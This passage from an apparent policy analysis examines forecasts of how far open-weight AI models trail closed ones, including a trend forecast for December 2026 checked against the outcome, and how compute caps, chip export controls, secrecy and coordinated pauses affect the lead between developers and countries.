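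They then extrapolated in several ways. Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. A simple trend in the AI systems' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and a trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. These dates span about 16 months, longer than most estimates of the lead. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot. A forecaster who can't date the acceleration to within a year has no way to estimate how large the gap between developers will be when it happens.

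Lifland and colleagues also think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen recipe would immediately remove the leader's advantage in methods, though not its advantage in chips. The leader could therefore suddenly lose much of its lead even in the scenario where it advances fastest.

### A forecast that came due

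On 22 June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026, a date that has already come. Dborin then did the same with 18 of the measures that Artificial Analysis publishes and found that their average lag had stayed just under five months throughout the period. The post's title gives the December date, but Dborin clearly doubted it and said that the gap might even be growing.

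By Raschka's count, the lag was 93 days on 3 December. The forecast that extended the headline index's trend in a straight line was off by three months. Assuming the average would stay the same was more accurate, with an error of a little under two months in the opposite direction.

The margin doesn't decide between the two forecasts, because neither is based on Raschka's index. The margin also depends on the date, since the lag was only 64 days a month earlier.

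The straight-line forecast failed because it assumed that coding would keep pulling the overall lag down at the old rate. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew moderately. Coding could not keep contributing as much because it had at most two months of lag left to lose.

The lag can fall without followers gaining on the leader. If the leader keeps three times the follower's effective compute while growth for both rises from sixfold to 15-fold a year, the lag falls from about seven months to five. A forecaster who extrapolates a single index should therefore find out which of its parts moved and whether faster progress by everyone could explain the change.

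### Policies that depend on where returns saturate

#### Compute caps

A cap on the size of training runs works only as long as better algorithms don't get around it. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP. The proposal acknowledges that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would be as good as one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The proposal would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which it acknowledges is controversial.

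If most algorithms need scale, a cap on compute would be much more effective, and restricting research would be less necessary. Forethought calculates that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every seven when compute was growing. At the slower rate, efficiency would grow about 25-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. Even 25-fold is probably too high, since developers can't repeat the switch to the Transformer.

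The AI 2040 proposal would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. This combination would be much harder to achieve if algorithms need scale.

A cap also removes the leader's advantage from larger runs, since followers eventually reach the cap and stop there too. A complete pause preserves the gap in ability, but Gan finds that a pause becomes easier to break as chips accumulate. In the main scenario, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of a pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have to detect the breach and respond within that time, so a longer pause requires more monitoring. Using made-up values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, Gan finds that both countries would have reason to keep an agreement for about 19 months,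 or 32 if monitoring cost half as much. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

#### Export controls

Controls on chip exports both increase the ratio in the lag formula and slow the follower's growth. If they cut the growth of a follower's training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a threefold gap in effective compute would become sixfold within a year, and the lag would rise from five months to about eleven. If returns to compute saturate early, the longer lag would mean little difference in ability, but the controls would still limit how many copies of a model a country could run.

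In practice the effect is smaller. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the US government introduced export controls in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years, but smuggling gave China access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped exports of computing power to most of the world, but the government later withdrew that rule.

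#### Protection of secrets

A secret method worth three times as much compute gives its owner a five-month lead if progress is equivalent to 15-fold growth in compute a year, and a one-year lead if it is equivalent to threefold growth, provided that rivals don't find the method themselves. Security therefore protects a longer lead when progress is slower. It matters most for a method that raises the limit on performance and least for one that works only at a scale the thief can't afford.

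Secrecy makes planning harder for everyone outside the laboratories. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying, after Anthropic's redactions, that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." If a government wants laboratories to guard their methods but also wants to know how far ahead they are, it needs a confidential way to see the figures.

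#### The governance window

Governments and companies can use the time between a new capability's first appearance in a leader's model and its spread to models that anyone can run. Some policy researchers call this period the governance window. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz gives an example from December 2026. After recent advances in cryptography, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. He suggests that the consequences could have been terrifying if American companies with closed models hadn't been well ahead.

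Defenders have about as long to prepare as followers take to match the capability in question, and followers are further behind in hacking than in most public tests. Even so, seven months is a short time to replace encryption across an economy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by researchers at the think tank IFP, proposes extending America's lead over China to gain more time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. This works if the government uses the extra months for defence and the measures that extend the lead don't also speed up the leader.

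Slowing the leader might lengthen the window too. The newsletter mtslive argues in *America First* that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow the development of open models elsewhere, because those depend partly on American progress. Gan's 81% would strongly support this if it were a measurement. The newsletter adds that companies could delay releases without slowing their internal work much. The leader's private advantage would then grow during what looked to the public like a pause.

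Other proposals try to avoid betting on one outcome. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. This would let the government slow the research without committing it to do so. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar strategy from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. RAND recommends spending now on whatever keeps options open, including tools to monitor compute and verify agreements, because nobody knows which path AI will take.

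InfoCom reports that Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors want developers to disclose how much of their research is automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. With those figures, regulators could check whether more compute and research still produced gains, and would not have to infer a leading laboratory's private progress from the models it chose to sell.
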